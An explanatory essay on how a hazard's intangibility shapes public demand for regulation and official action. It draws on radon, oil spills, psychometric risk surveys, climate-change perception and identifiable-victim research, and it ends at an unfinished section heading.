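# How the intangibility of a hazard affects public and official willingness to regulate it

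## What makes a hazard intangible?

A hazard is intangible to the degree that people cannot perceive it, or the harm it does, directly and have to learn of it from instruments, statistics or experts. An oil spill is highly tangible because people can see it without instruments. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in its *Exxon Valdez Spill Profile*. The oil spread over 1,300 miles of shoreline and killed or injured more than 250,000 seabirds, according to a government estimate reported by E&E News (2019). Congress had shown little interest in the matter before the spill, according to *1990*, a history of the Oil Pollution Act by Alyeska Pipeline, which operates the Alaskan pipeline. Within 17 months of the spill, both houses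 had unanimously approved the act and President George H. W. Bush had signed it.

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium decays in rock and soil, and it enters houses through cracks in floors and gaps around pipes. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Radon* (2023), it has no smell, colour or taste. A family can therefore live above a high concentration for decades without noticing. The EPA, in *Prevent Lung Cancer by Testing Your Home for Radon* (2025), attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to the gas.

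The spill and the gas differ in much more than visibility, so comparing them doesn't show that governments act on what voters can see. The oil came from a ship whose owner later agreed to pay $900 million in civil claims, whereas radon comes out of the ground. The wreck happened on one night in one place, while radon deaths occur all over the country every year. Tanker rules apply to oil companies, while rules for existing basements would apply to householders. Any of these differences might explain why the spill provoked the stronger response, and the word "intangible" covers several of them.

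### Five properties under one word

At least five properties go by the name of intangibility, and a hazard can have some of them without the rest.

In the plainest sense, a hazard is intangible when people cannot perceive the agent itself. *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards* (Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel, 2021) defines invisible hazards as risks that people cannot see and often cannot touch, taste or smell, such as asbestos fibres, mould spores and the virus that causes COVID-19. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought such hazards marked off a whole era. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), he wrote that earlier hazards "assaulted the nose or the eyes". Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century, for example, reportedly choked on its fumes rather than drowning. Radioactivity and toxins in food, by contrast, become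 visible only through what Beck called the "sensory organs" of science, meaning theories, experiments and measuring instruments. Imperceptible hazards are not unique to one era, since plague bacteria were also invisible and radon is older than any industry, but people do depend on instruments to detect them.

Whether a hazard is invisible is separate from how long its harm takes to appear. A gas leak at a refinery and a new virus can both be invisible and do their harm within hours or days, which is why Skotnes and colleagues distinguish them from radon, asbestos and chemicals in food, whose effects may take years to show. Beck's extreme case is a hazard that harms only the children of the people who encountered it. Delay makes regulation harder for legislators in a way that invisibility alone does not, because people bear the cost of a rule now, while the benefit goes to people who avoid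 illness later, perhaps after everyone who voted for the rule has left office.

A hazard can also be intangible because its victims are hard to identify. According to Gonzalez, a nuclear safety official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), high doses of radiation cause injuries that a doctor can detect in an individual, whereas low doses cause illness so rarely that only studies of large populations can detect it. After a high acute dose of about one gray or more, doctors can attribute certain tissue damage to radiation without doubt if they can rule out other causes, according to a United Nations account of the findings of its scientific committee on radiation. The gray is a unit for the energy that tissue absorbs.

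Below that level the victims are statistical. According to WHO, the risk of lung cancer rises by about 16% for every increase of 100 becquerels per cubic metre in the long-term average radon concentration (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second). In a group where 100 people would otherwise get lung cancer, that increase would raise the number to about 116. No examination can show which 16 cases the radon caused, and for any one patient the probability that it was the cause is 16/116, or about 14%. In general, if an exposure raises a risk by a fraction *r*, the probability of causation is *r*/(1 + *r*), assuming that the exposure adds cases and does not merely hasten ones that would have occurred anyway. This probability exceeds one half only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. Some countries base compensation schemes for radiation workers with cancer on estimates of this sort,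 as the IAEA has described.

The cause may also be hard to trace even when the damage is visible, as in Beck's example of the dying forests of West Germany. So long as people blamed bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office, the trouble looked like bad luck or sloppy management. Once they blamed industry, they argued over whether the culprit was sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, and whether it came from cars, power plants or the chimneys of neighbouring countries. With so many contributors, Beck wrote, "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause." Radon presents the reverse difficulty, because scientists agree about what it does to a population but cannot say what it did to a given patient. Regulators can act more easily under uncertainty about individual patients than under uncertainty about the culprit, because they need to know whom a rule should bind.

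Finally, people may depend on someone else for everything they know about the hazard. This dependence is mild when they can check what they are told. A householder who distrusts the official line on radon can buy a small detector. In one of the Norwegian disputes that Skotnes and colleagues examined, parents who distrusted the municipality's experts hired their own, who came to different conclusions, though this did not settle the dispute. The dependence is severe when the maker of a hazard holds the only information, because outsiders have nothing to check it against. Fischhoff (2022), a psychologist who studies risk communication, points out that the people in charge of a technology may have something to hide, but may equally see no need to discuss risks that they believe they are keeping at acceptable levels. Developers of large AI models are a current case. *The 2025 Foundation Model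 Transparency Index* (2025), which scores these companies out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect.

The table places five hazards on the five properties. The entries describe typical cases, and exceptions are easy to find.

| Hazard | Can people sense the agent? | When does harm appear? | Who are the victims? | Can anyone trace the cause? | Who holds the knowledge? |
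|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation (low dose) | No | After years or decades | A surplus in cancer statistics | For a population, not for a patient | Scientists, agencies, plant operators |
| Toxic chemical | Sometimes, by taste or smell | Within hours, or after decades | Named people after a poisoning, statistical ones after low exposure | Often in dispute, since people take in many substances | Toxicologists and the manufacturer |
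| Virus | No, though sick people are visible | Within days or weeks | Mostly named patients | A test finds the virus; its origin may stay in dispute | Laboratories and health agencies |
| Cyber attack | No, though a locked screen is plain to see | From seconds to months | Usually a named organisation, sometimes its customers too | The method often, the attacker less often | The organisation attacked and security firms |
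| AI system | Users see the output, not the workings | At once for some harms, at an unknown date for others | Some named, some statistical, some hypothetical | With difficulty: developer, deployer and user all play a part | Chiefly the developer |

In everyday speech "intangible" often means "not physical", but whether a hazard is physical affects only whether people can sense the agent. Radiation is as physical as anything in the table, yet at low doses it is hard to grasp by nearly every criterion. A cyber attack consists only of instructions to a machine, but it can have a named victim and an immediate effect. The fact that an AI system is software is therefore weak evidence of how intangible its harms are, and those harms vary a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes some risks of general-purpose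 AI as already producing documented harm and others as uncertain but possibly severe. It describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

### Hazard, risk and response

A hazard is a source of possible harm. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) definition covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. The revised list that UNDRR issued in 2025 has 281 entries, including cyber threats as well as floods and chemical spills.

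PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines disaster risk as the likelihood of loss of life, injury or damage in a given period. Analysts often express the size of a risk as an expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its extent, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths counts as five expected deaths. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge a hazard to be, whatever the measured danger. Psychologists sort the judgments behind it into two broad groups. Dread risk covers qualities such as dread, lack of control and catastrophic potential, and unknown risk covers whether a hazard is unobservable, new, delayed in its effects or poorly understood.

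Demand for regulation is how much people say they want rules to restrict the hazard. It may not match the size of the risk, or even its perceived size. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that it matters whether people expose themselves or somebody else to a danger in order to earn a fortune, even if the expected loss is the same. Salience is the attention an issue gets compared with other issues. The Hot or Cool Institute observes that someone may agree that the risks of climate change are high and still give the subject low priority. Official action includes the laws governments pass, the limits they set, and the inspections they pay for. It also includes advice, which is weaker than a rule. For example, the EPA recommends that owners fix homes with radon above a certain level, but doesn't require them to.

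A case from western Norway shows how much these can differ. A municipality found asbestos sheets in a school. The asbestos was the hazard, but the risk depended largely on whether anyone would disturb the sheets, since the danger lies in the dust. The municipality wanted to close the school, and the parents objected. Officials wanted stronger action than the public did, even though children were the ones in danger and parents are usually quick to worry about them. Skotnes and colleagues presume that other concerns, such as keeping a local school, mattered more to the parents. The parents may have considered the danger trivial, or serious but worth accepting to keep the school, and an observer could not tell which from their opposition alone.

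### Three rival answers

One view is that intangibility weakens the response to a hazard, because people's alarm depends on cues and an unseen hazard supplies none. The psychologist Robert Jay Lifton said that nuclear weapons and other abstract threats pose a problem of "imagining the real". *The Problem of Imagining the Real*, in the anthropology magazine *Sapiens*, applied the phrase to COVID-19 and asked how anyone could make a remote danger as present as a shark's fin a few yards away. On this view, people who do not feel the danger will not press for rules, and officials will have no visible benefit to weigh against a rule's visible costs.

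The opposite view is just as common. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, says that people fear a risk more the harder it is to understand, and still more if it is invisible. The reasoning is that people who cannot perceive a hazard cannot tell when it has gone away, and must rely on strangers to tell them. For example, people can neither see nor feel the electric and magnetic fields around power lines and mobile phone masts, and EMF-Portal's *Risk communication* describes intense public controversy over where to put the lines and masts.

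On the third view, intangibility can raise or lower willingness to regulate, depending on how much dread the hazard arouses, whether there is someone to blame, and whether a triggering event has drawn public attention to it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) is most naturally read this way. It tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern, and argues that hazards interact with psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes that can strengthen or weaken the response. Beck gives a reason why unseen hazards might be especially open to this. People first encounter such a hazard as knowledge, so others can magnify it or play it down by changing what people know.

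These views lead to different predictions about two hazards that carry about the same measured risk and differ mainly in how well people can perceive them. If intangibility dampens the response, the less perceptible hazard should attract less demand for regulation and looser rules, and a device or picture that makes it visible should increase demand and lead to stricter rules. Stricter treatment of the unseen hazard would count against this view. If intangibility magnifies the response, the less perceptible hazard should attract more demand and stricter rules, and making it visible should calm people down. Widespread indifference to a deadly and well-publicised unseen hazard would be hard to reconcile with this second view.

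The strongest evidence for the conditional view would be a single unseen agent that causes uproar in one setting and indifference in another, with the difference following dread, blame or a recent accident. The view would fail if researchers held those features constant and found that intangibility still pushed the response in the same direction every time. Unlike the other views, it can fit any record if its defenders choose the conditions afterwards, so it is credible only where they name the conditions beforehand.

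Intangibility may affect public and official responses differently. It could raise perceived risk without changing official action, if frightened people do not know whom to petition or what to ask for. It could also leave the public unconcerned while agency specialists, who have the instruments and read the statistics, write strict rules that few people requested. Researchers would therefore need both surveys of public fear and counts of statutes, because neither reliably indicates the other.

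## Do people want stricter rules for hazards they cannot see?

Surveys suggest that people want strict rules for hazards they dread, and that whether they can observe a hazard matters much less. The evidence comes mainly from psychometric studies, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. These studies measure perceived risk better than demand for regulation. They also group visibility with other features, so it is hard to tell its separate effect.

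### How the method works

The method grew out of a disagreement about how to find out what level of risk people accept. Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that society had already settled the matter by trial and error, so an analyst could infer acceptable levels of risk from existing figures. He concluded that the public would tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, recount how doubts about Starr's assumptions prompted a study that put the question to people directly. Fischhoff and four colleagues published it in 1978 as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

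The participants were members of the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or their spouses. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording. Some of its participants ranked the hazards by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so a hazard scored 200 was twenty times as risky as the lowest. Others did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be. According to the instructions, an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice".

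Finally, everyone rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death or injury follows, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, and how far skill or care can prevent harm. They also covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people feel a gut-level dread of it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

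The researchers average each rating over all participants to get a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of scales across the hazards. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, for example, the scale from new to old had a correlation of −0.86 with the scale from known to unknown among those exposed. Participants generally rated newer risks as less well understood by the people exposed to them. Because scales overlap like this, the nine together provide much less than nine separate pieces of information.

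Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that reproduce most of these correlations. A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In 1978 the dread scale had loadings of 0.67 and 0.60 on two factors, which together accounted for 0.67² + 0.60² = 0.81, or 81%, of the variation in average dread between hazards. A factor's share of the variation in the whole table is the sum of its squared loadings on all nine scales, divided by nine. In 1978 this was 59% for the factor that researchers later labelled unknown risk and 21% for the one they labelled dread risk. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, the shares were 47% and 37%.

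The table gives the loadings from both studies. Each row names the high end of the scale.

| Scale | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed harm | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
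| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The dread-risk and unknown-risk factors were not fully distinct in 1978. The dread scale loaded slightly more heavily on unknown risk than on dread risk, so the hazards people found unfamiliar also tended to frighten them. By 2013 the two factors had separated. The loadings also depend on how an analyst draws the axes, since rotating them changes the loadings but not the hazards' positions relative to one another. Fox-Glassman and Weber saw no gain from rotation and did not rotate their axes, while *Rating the Risks*, an earlier account of ratings of the same 30 hazards, used rotated ones. The factors are best thought of as a convenient summary of the ratings, which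 another analyst might divide differently.

None of the nine scales measured whether people can observe the hazard. The scales for delay and knowledge come close, but a hazard can be imperceptible and well understood, as radon is. Observability was one of 18 characteristics that Slovic and colleagues later used to map 81 hazards. On this map, it is part of the factor called unknown risk. The dread risk factor also includes unfair distribution, danger to future generations and other features missing from the nine scales. Several studies found a third factor, which reflects how many people are exposed to a hazard. Unknown risk is fairly close to intangibility, although it doesn't cover whether anyone can identify the victims.

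Researchers have since applied the two factors to subjects as different as avian flu, genetically modified food, financial decisions and AI.

### Dread and the demand for rules

Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's position on the map predicted quite well how strictly lay people wanted it regulated, and that dread risk mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation to reduce it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, add that unknown risk tends not to correlate highly with perceived risk. That remark is about perceived risk, so unknown risk could still have some separate influence on demand for regulation. Unknown risk does affect how people interpret accidents. *Characterizing perceived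 risk*, which reports three surveys of this kind, treated the wish for less risk and the wish for regulation as separate from the ratings of the hazards' characteristics.

Radioactive waste and microwave ovens both involve invisible radiation, and Slovic and colleagues place both among the hazards that score high on unknown risk. Their map predicts that people will want much stricter rules for the waste, because it also scores high on dread, whereas microwave ovens score on the low side, near contraceptives, water chlorination and antibiotics. If unknown risk governed demand for regulation, people should want roughly similar rules for each. The two hazards differ in many other ways. An oven's owner chose to buy it, can switch it off and benefits from it, while people who live near a waste store may have had no say and may get nothing in return. The dread factor measures several of these differences.

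Visible hazards, such as large dams, can also arouse dread. People rate both large dams and commercial aviation high on dread, even though they regard the risks as well known.

Nuclear power and medical X-rays are a closer comparison, since both expose people to ionising radiation. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave nuclear power an average of 5.28 out of 7 for dread and X-rays only 2.49. Yet X-rays were the more intangible hazard on two other scales, with their harm rated as more delayed (5.74 against 4.39) and slightly less well known to the people exposed (3.89 against 3.59). Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, had already used this contrast to argue against the idea that people fear nuclear power because radiation is invisible and its damage irreversible.

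The same pattern holds across the full list of 30 hazards. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed ratings from 95 lay people and found that perceived risk correlated at 0.71 with how likely a mishap was to be fatal and at 0.68 with dread. It correlated only weakly with the features closest to intangibility, at 0.09 for how soon harm appears and 0.24 for each of the knowledge scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's results go further, since unknown risk appeared to reduce perceived risk. Their model, which explained 60% of the differences between hazards, was approximately

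perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.5 × (unknown risk) + 4.4 × (dread risk).

A hazard that scored one point higher on both factors would therefore have almost the same perceived risk. This may not show that intangibility weakens people's response, because the unknown-risk factor includes more than intangibility. In the 2013 data, unknown risk had a loading of −0.70 on fatality, because the poorly known items on the list included food colouring and spray cans, which people do not expect to kill them. Unknown risk may appear to lower perceived risk partly because these products seem harmless.

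The unknown-risk factor may also combine features that push perceived risk in opposite directions. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine scales separately, each point towards newness raised perceived risk by about 14 points, and each point towards better knowledge among those exposed raised it by about 17. These figures suggest that people see more risk in new hazards and less in hazards that those exposed know little about. The separate figures are shaky, because novelty and ignorance nearly always occurred together and the data covered only 30 hazards.

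Experts ranked the hazards differently than the lay groups did. League members and students ranked nuclear power first of the 30, members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. League members ranked X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them seventh. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of annual deaths and showed little relation to dread. Slovic and colleagues presume that experts also think about annual deaths when they consider what to regulate. If so, agency specialists might want tighter control of an undramatic hazard like X-rays than voters do, and feel less urgency about a dreaded one. But the surveys asked experts how risky the hazards were, and their answers may not predict what they would decide about a rule.

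### From perceived risk to wanting less of it

Slovic and colleagues found that the hazards people rated as riskiest were mostly the ones they most wanted made safer. Across the 30 hazards, the correlation between average perceived risk and average desire for risk reduction was 0.81. Because these are averages, the correlation doesn't establish that the people who worry most about pesticides are the ones who most want to restrict them. Someone may think a hazard is very risky and still not want anyone to restrict it.

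Slovic and colleagues also compared individuals' answers about one hazard at a time. The correlation between how risky people thought a hazard was and their desire to see it reduced averaged 0.43. It was 0.58 for nuclear power and 0.48 for bicycles, and it fell below 0.20 for only two of the 30 hazards. A correlation of 0.43 means that one measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other, compared with about 66% for the correlation of 0.81 between averages. Someone's opinion of how risky a hazard is therefore helps predict whether they want it reduced, but much less well than the comparison of averages implies.

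Both figures measure the desire for less risk, which is not quite the same as demand for regulation. The question gave legislation as an example of serious action, but a person could want safer cars and still prefer to leave the improvements to manufacturers.

The replication casts doubt on even this link. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 75 who passed a check that they had read the instructions. The ranking of hazards by perceived risk had barely changed since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. But people seemed more content with the present risk, calling it acceptable in 66% of their judgments, up from 40% in 1978, and wanting more safety in 26%, down from 50%. Perceived risk also no longer predicted how much safer people wanted things to be.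 The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.25 among participants who rated benefits first, and from 0.66 to 0.19 among those who rated risks first. Neither 2013 figure differed significantly from zero.

Such a change could have ordinary causes. Many of the products had become safer, often because of regulation, and people may accept a high risk once they believe somebody is managing it. The estimates are also imprecise because they cover only 30 hazards. An observed correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

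But some of the numbers behind the result are hard to believe. Participants who had rated risks said, on average, that skiing should be 12.1 times safer and police work 12.4 times safer, but that pesticides and commercial aviation could both be riskier. The sample, more than half of whom were Democrats, also apparently thought the current level of risk from handguns and smoking was about right, even though handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list.

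A figure as high as 12.1 for skiing is hard to reach, because it is a geometric mean in which everyone who finds the risk acceptable counts as 1. If half the group found skiing acceptable and the other half wanted it safer, the second half's answers must have had a geometric mean of 12.1², or about 146 times safer.

A few careless answers could distort the average for one hazard, but they are unlikely to explain why a separate group, who had rated benefits, also gave their largest adjustments to police work, skiing and motor vehicles, in that order. The figures may belong to other hazards and have ended up in the wrong rows, which would be enough to hide a real correlation, but only the raw data could confirm this. Even without that confirmation, the odd values make the null result weak evidence that perceived risk is unrelated to the desire to reduce it. They do not cast doubt on the stable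 ranking of perceived risk, which does not depend on the adjustment figures.

### What the averages hide

Averaging people's ratings makes the psychometric method look more powerful than it is. When Slovic and colleagues compared hazards, dread had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived risk, but the mean correlation was only 0.19 when they compared people's ratings of the same hazard. Dread therefore explains why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles much better than why some people fear nuclear power and others don't. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept the general criticism, citing Marris and colleagues (1997), and note that averages probably make individuals' judgments look more consistent than they are.

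Slovic and colleagues reply that low figures should be expected when researchers compare individuals. One person's careless answer has little effect on an average but weakens a correlation between individuals, and some people avoid extreme numbers however strongly they feel. If nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain the remaining disagreements about it. Gardner and colleagues (1982) tried to avoid this problem by seeking out people who disagreed, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among their 367 respondents, they found many of the relationships that earlier studies had found between hazards. The reply is reasonable, but it does not show that a pattern among hazards can predict how a given citizen will respond to a proposed rule.

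A second difficulty is that the characteristics of real hazards often occur together. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities from a survey of 175 people. They used regression, which estimates each characteristic's effect while holding the others constant. Newer hazards aroused more dread when newness was the only characteristic in the model, but this effect largely vanished when the other characteristics were added. The effect of voluntariness faded in the same way. Threats to future generations had the strongest effect on both dread and perceived risk.

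Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions included no measure of observability, so they do not show whether it would have remained a predictor alongside the other variables. They do show how easily invisibility could appear to cause alarm without having any effect of its own, if many invisible hazards also threaten future generations. The result for delay is also weak. Gregory and Mendelsohn interpreted their main model as linking more immediate harm to greater dread and perceived risk, but this effect shrank considerably when they recoded the seven-point scales.

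Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people gave lower ratings of dread and risk to things that brought them pleasure or economic gain. They concluded that a risk rating is partly a judgment about whether something leaves people better off on balance. This would help explain why people tolerate microwave ovens, and the explanation doesn't depend on how visible the hazard is. Fox-Glassman and Weber, however, found no relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and adding benefit to their model did not improve it. The two results may be compatible, because Fox-Glassman and Weber asked about benefits to society as a whole, whereas Gregory and Mendelsohn measured personal pleasure separately and found that it mattered more than economic gain.

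The wording of a question can also change the answer. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their average was 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000 cases. Psychometric surveys compare hazards under a single wording, so a phrase that inflates every rating equally does not affect the comparison, but one that affects some hazards more than others would distort it. The stable ranking between 1978 and 2013 does not rule out such distortion, because both studies used almost the same instructions.

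The scales researchers choose also affect the results. When Earle and Lindell asked people open-ended questions about hazardous industrial facilities, nobody mentioned future generations, the concern that best explained perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis. People may care about future generations when asked about them but not think of them otherwise.

Questionnaires make people give every hazard the same few seconds of attention, which is a particular problem for studying unseen hazards because they may not get that attention in ordinary life. The map of 81 hazards, for example, includes cadmium and trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, and participants had to rate both even if they had never thought about them. The surveys can therefore show how people judge an unseen danger once someone has pointed it out, but not whether anyone would have noticed it or asked for a rule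 otherwise.

Slovic and colleagues proposed a design that would separate visibility from dread. Researchers would write descriptions of hazards, varying each characteristic independently, and ask people to judge the descriptions. Two imaginary hazards could then be equally dreadful and differ only in whether anyone could observe them. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that some combinations may not exist in reality and that people may find such abstract descriptions hard to judge.

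## Why do some unseen dangers leave people unmoved?

Climate change helps show why people ignore some unseen hazards when no survey is drawing attention to them. People can't feel the planet's average temperature rise over several decades. They learn of it from scientists' measurements, and much of the harm lies in the future. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why citizens and officials were so much less worried about it than climate scientists. She started from the premise that worry moves people to act more than calculation does, and that people are more reliably worried by suffering harm than by reading about it.

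### Learning from experience

Suppose a harmful event has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and people judge the risk only by what happens to them over 20 years. About 82% of them (0.99²⁰) would never experience the event. The other 18% would experience it at least once, which suggests an annual rate of 5% or more, at least five times the true one. The average of everyone's estimates would be about right, but a large majority would think the risk was zero.

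People also give recent events more weight than old ones. In the learning models that Weber draws on, each new outcome adjusts the impression left by earlier ones. If, for example, the latest year always makes up a fifth of the impression, a disaster counts for 20% of it at first and less than 1% after 14 quiet years. Concern is therefore likely to be too low most of the time and too high just after a disaster.

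In 2004, Weber, Shafir and Blais used two decks of cards to test whether people respond differently to a risk when they learn about it from experience rather than from a description. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the tenth paid nothing, so both decks were worth $9 on average. Some participants sampled cards from both decks for as long as they liked before drawing one for real money, and only 24% of them chose the sure $9. Others saw pie charts of what the decks contained, and 72% chose it. The rare card that paid nothing deterred fewer people when they had to discover it by sampling than when a chart showed it to them.

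Rarity does not fully explain the difference, however. Neither outcome was rare in a choice between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2 or nothing, yet 58% of the samplers took the sure dollar, compared with 24% of those who saw the charts.

Applying the result to climate change raises a bigger problem, because it implies that warnings about the climate should have caused too much alarm. Most people know about climate change from description, and people who read about small probabilities usually give them too much weight. Weber gives the example of parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccination. Some then refuse the vaccine, while doctors who remember thousands of uneventful injections recommend it.

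Weber suggests that dread may determine whether people exaggerate or disregard a risk they know only from description. If they picture climate change as a gradual shift in the weather, it seems familiar and controllable, since someone who finds Miami too hot can move to Vancouver. Only the prospect of rapid, catastrophic change, or of hardship for future generations, is likely to frighten them. This is plausible, but it means that lack of experience cannot explain the indifference unless dread ratings are also taken into account.

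Direct experience seems to increase concern. Timmons, Papadopoulos and Lunn (2024), in *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks*, cite surveys in which people reported more concern about the environment, and more support for policies to protect it, after wildfires, rising seas or merely warm days. A warm day is very poor evidence about the climate, so people may be responding more to the reminder than to the information. People also learn nothing about climate change from a flood or hurricane unless they believe the two are connected.

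### Harm that is hard to picture

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby, in *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*, repeat the standard example of someone who estimates the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who had one. Unseen hazards leave few such memories. Someone may remember a neighbour's death in a heatwave but know of no death that they would attribute to a rise in average temperature.

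Asking people to picture a harm that they cannot picture may reassure them. In a 1985 experiment, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a fictitious disease spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

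The students were judging their own chances of catching an invented illness, which differs from wanting the government to act on a real one. Availability can also raise concern about unseen hazards, because people can picture the harm without seeing the agent. Kasperson and colleagues mention the mushroom clouds that people associate with nuclear energy, and note that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much coverage each cause receives.

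Even a hazard's name can bring an image to mind. Weber reports that people fear "mad cow disease" more than the same illness under its scientific names. She also says that George W. Bush's White House told government departments to use "climate change" instead of "global warming", though she doubts that even "global warming" had especially frightening associations.

### Victims without names

The victims of many unseen hazards are statistical, and people may care less about a number than about a person. In the best-known test, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate some of the money to a charity working in Africa. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

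Identifying a victim has only a small average effect on people's willingness to help, so the fact that nobody can name the people whom a given tonne of carbon dioxide will harm may explain little of the indifference to climate change. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found a correlation of only 0.05 between identification and willingness to help, which means that identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in responses. The effect was larger under some conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. Maier, Wong and Feldman's large 2023 replication of the 2007 experiment found no effect.

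Nearly all of the research on identifiable victims concerns charity, where a donor may feel that the money will help the child in the picture. A limit on emissions helps no one in particular, and people may judge it by other standards, such as fairness or cost. The lack of named victims probably explains little of the public's indifference to climate change, although a story about a single victim could be useful to a campaign or a newspaper.

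### Does distance make people indifferent?

Trope and Liberman, whose theory Weber summarises, proposed that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. For example, people think of a conference two years away as an opportunity to present research, but a conference on Monday makes them think of packing and a flight. Abstract ideas arouse less feeling. This works against climate policy in two ways, because its costs are near and concrete while its benefits are distant and abstract.

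People also discount the future unevenly. Economists often describe this with the formula *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *V* is what a benefit is worth to a person now, *A* is its size, *D* is the delay in years, and *k* measures the person's impatience. If *k* is 0.25, a benefit of 100 is worth 80 after a delay of one year, a loss of 20%. Extending the delay from five years to six lowers the value from about 44 to 40, a loss of only 10%. The value drops most steeply at the start, which counts against any policy that requires a sacrifice today. Weber regards the formula as mostly a restatement of the behaviour, and she is right that it does not explain the impatience.

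To explain this, she, Johnson and others proposed that people deciding whether to wait think first of arguments for having something now, which makes it harder to think of arguments for waiting. When the experimenters asked people to list the reasons for waiting first, the discounting shrank drastically. If the order of people's thoughts matters this much, delay does not have a fixed effect on how much they care.

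Weber thought that bringing future events closer in time and space was a promising way to raise concern, but later research has been discouraging. Brügger and colleagues reviewed the idea in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 and concluded that studies of messages about nearby consequences had not found the expected increase in action or in support for climate policy. They argued that such messages can work, do nothing or backfire, depending on the audience. In 2023, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute argued that most people already think of climate change as happening here and now. If so, distance cannot be the main reason for a weak response, and messages about how close the threat is only repeat what most people already believe.

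### The competition for attention

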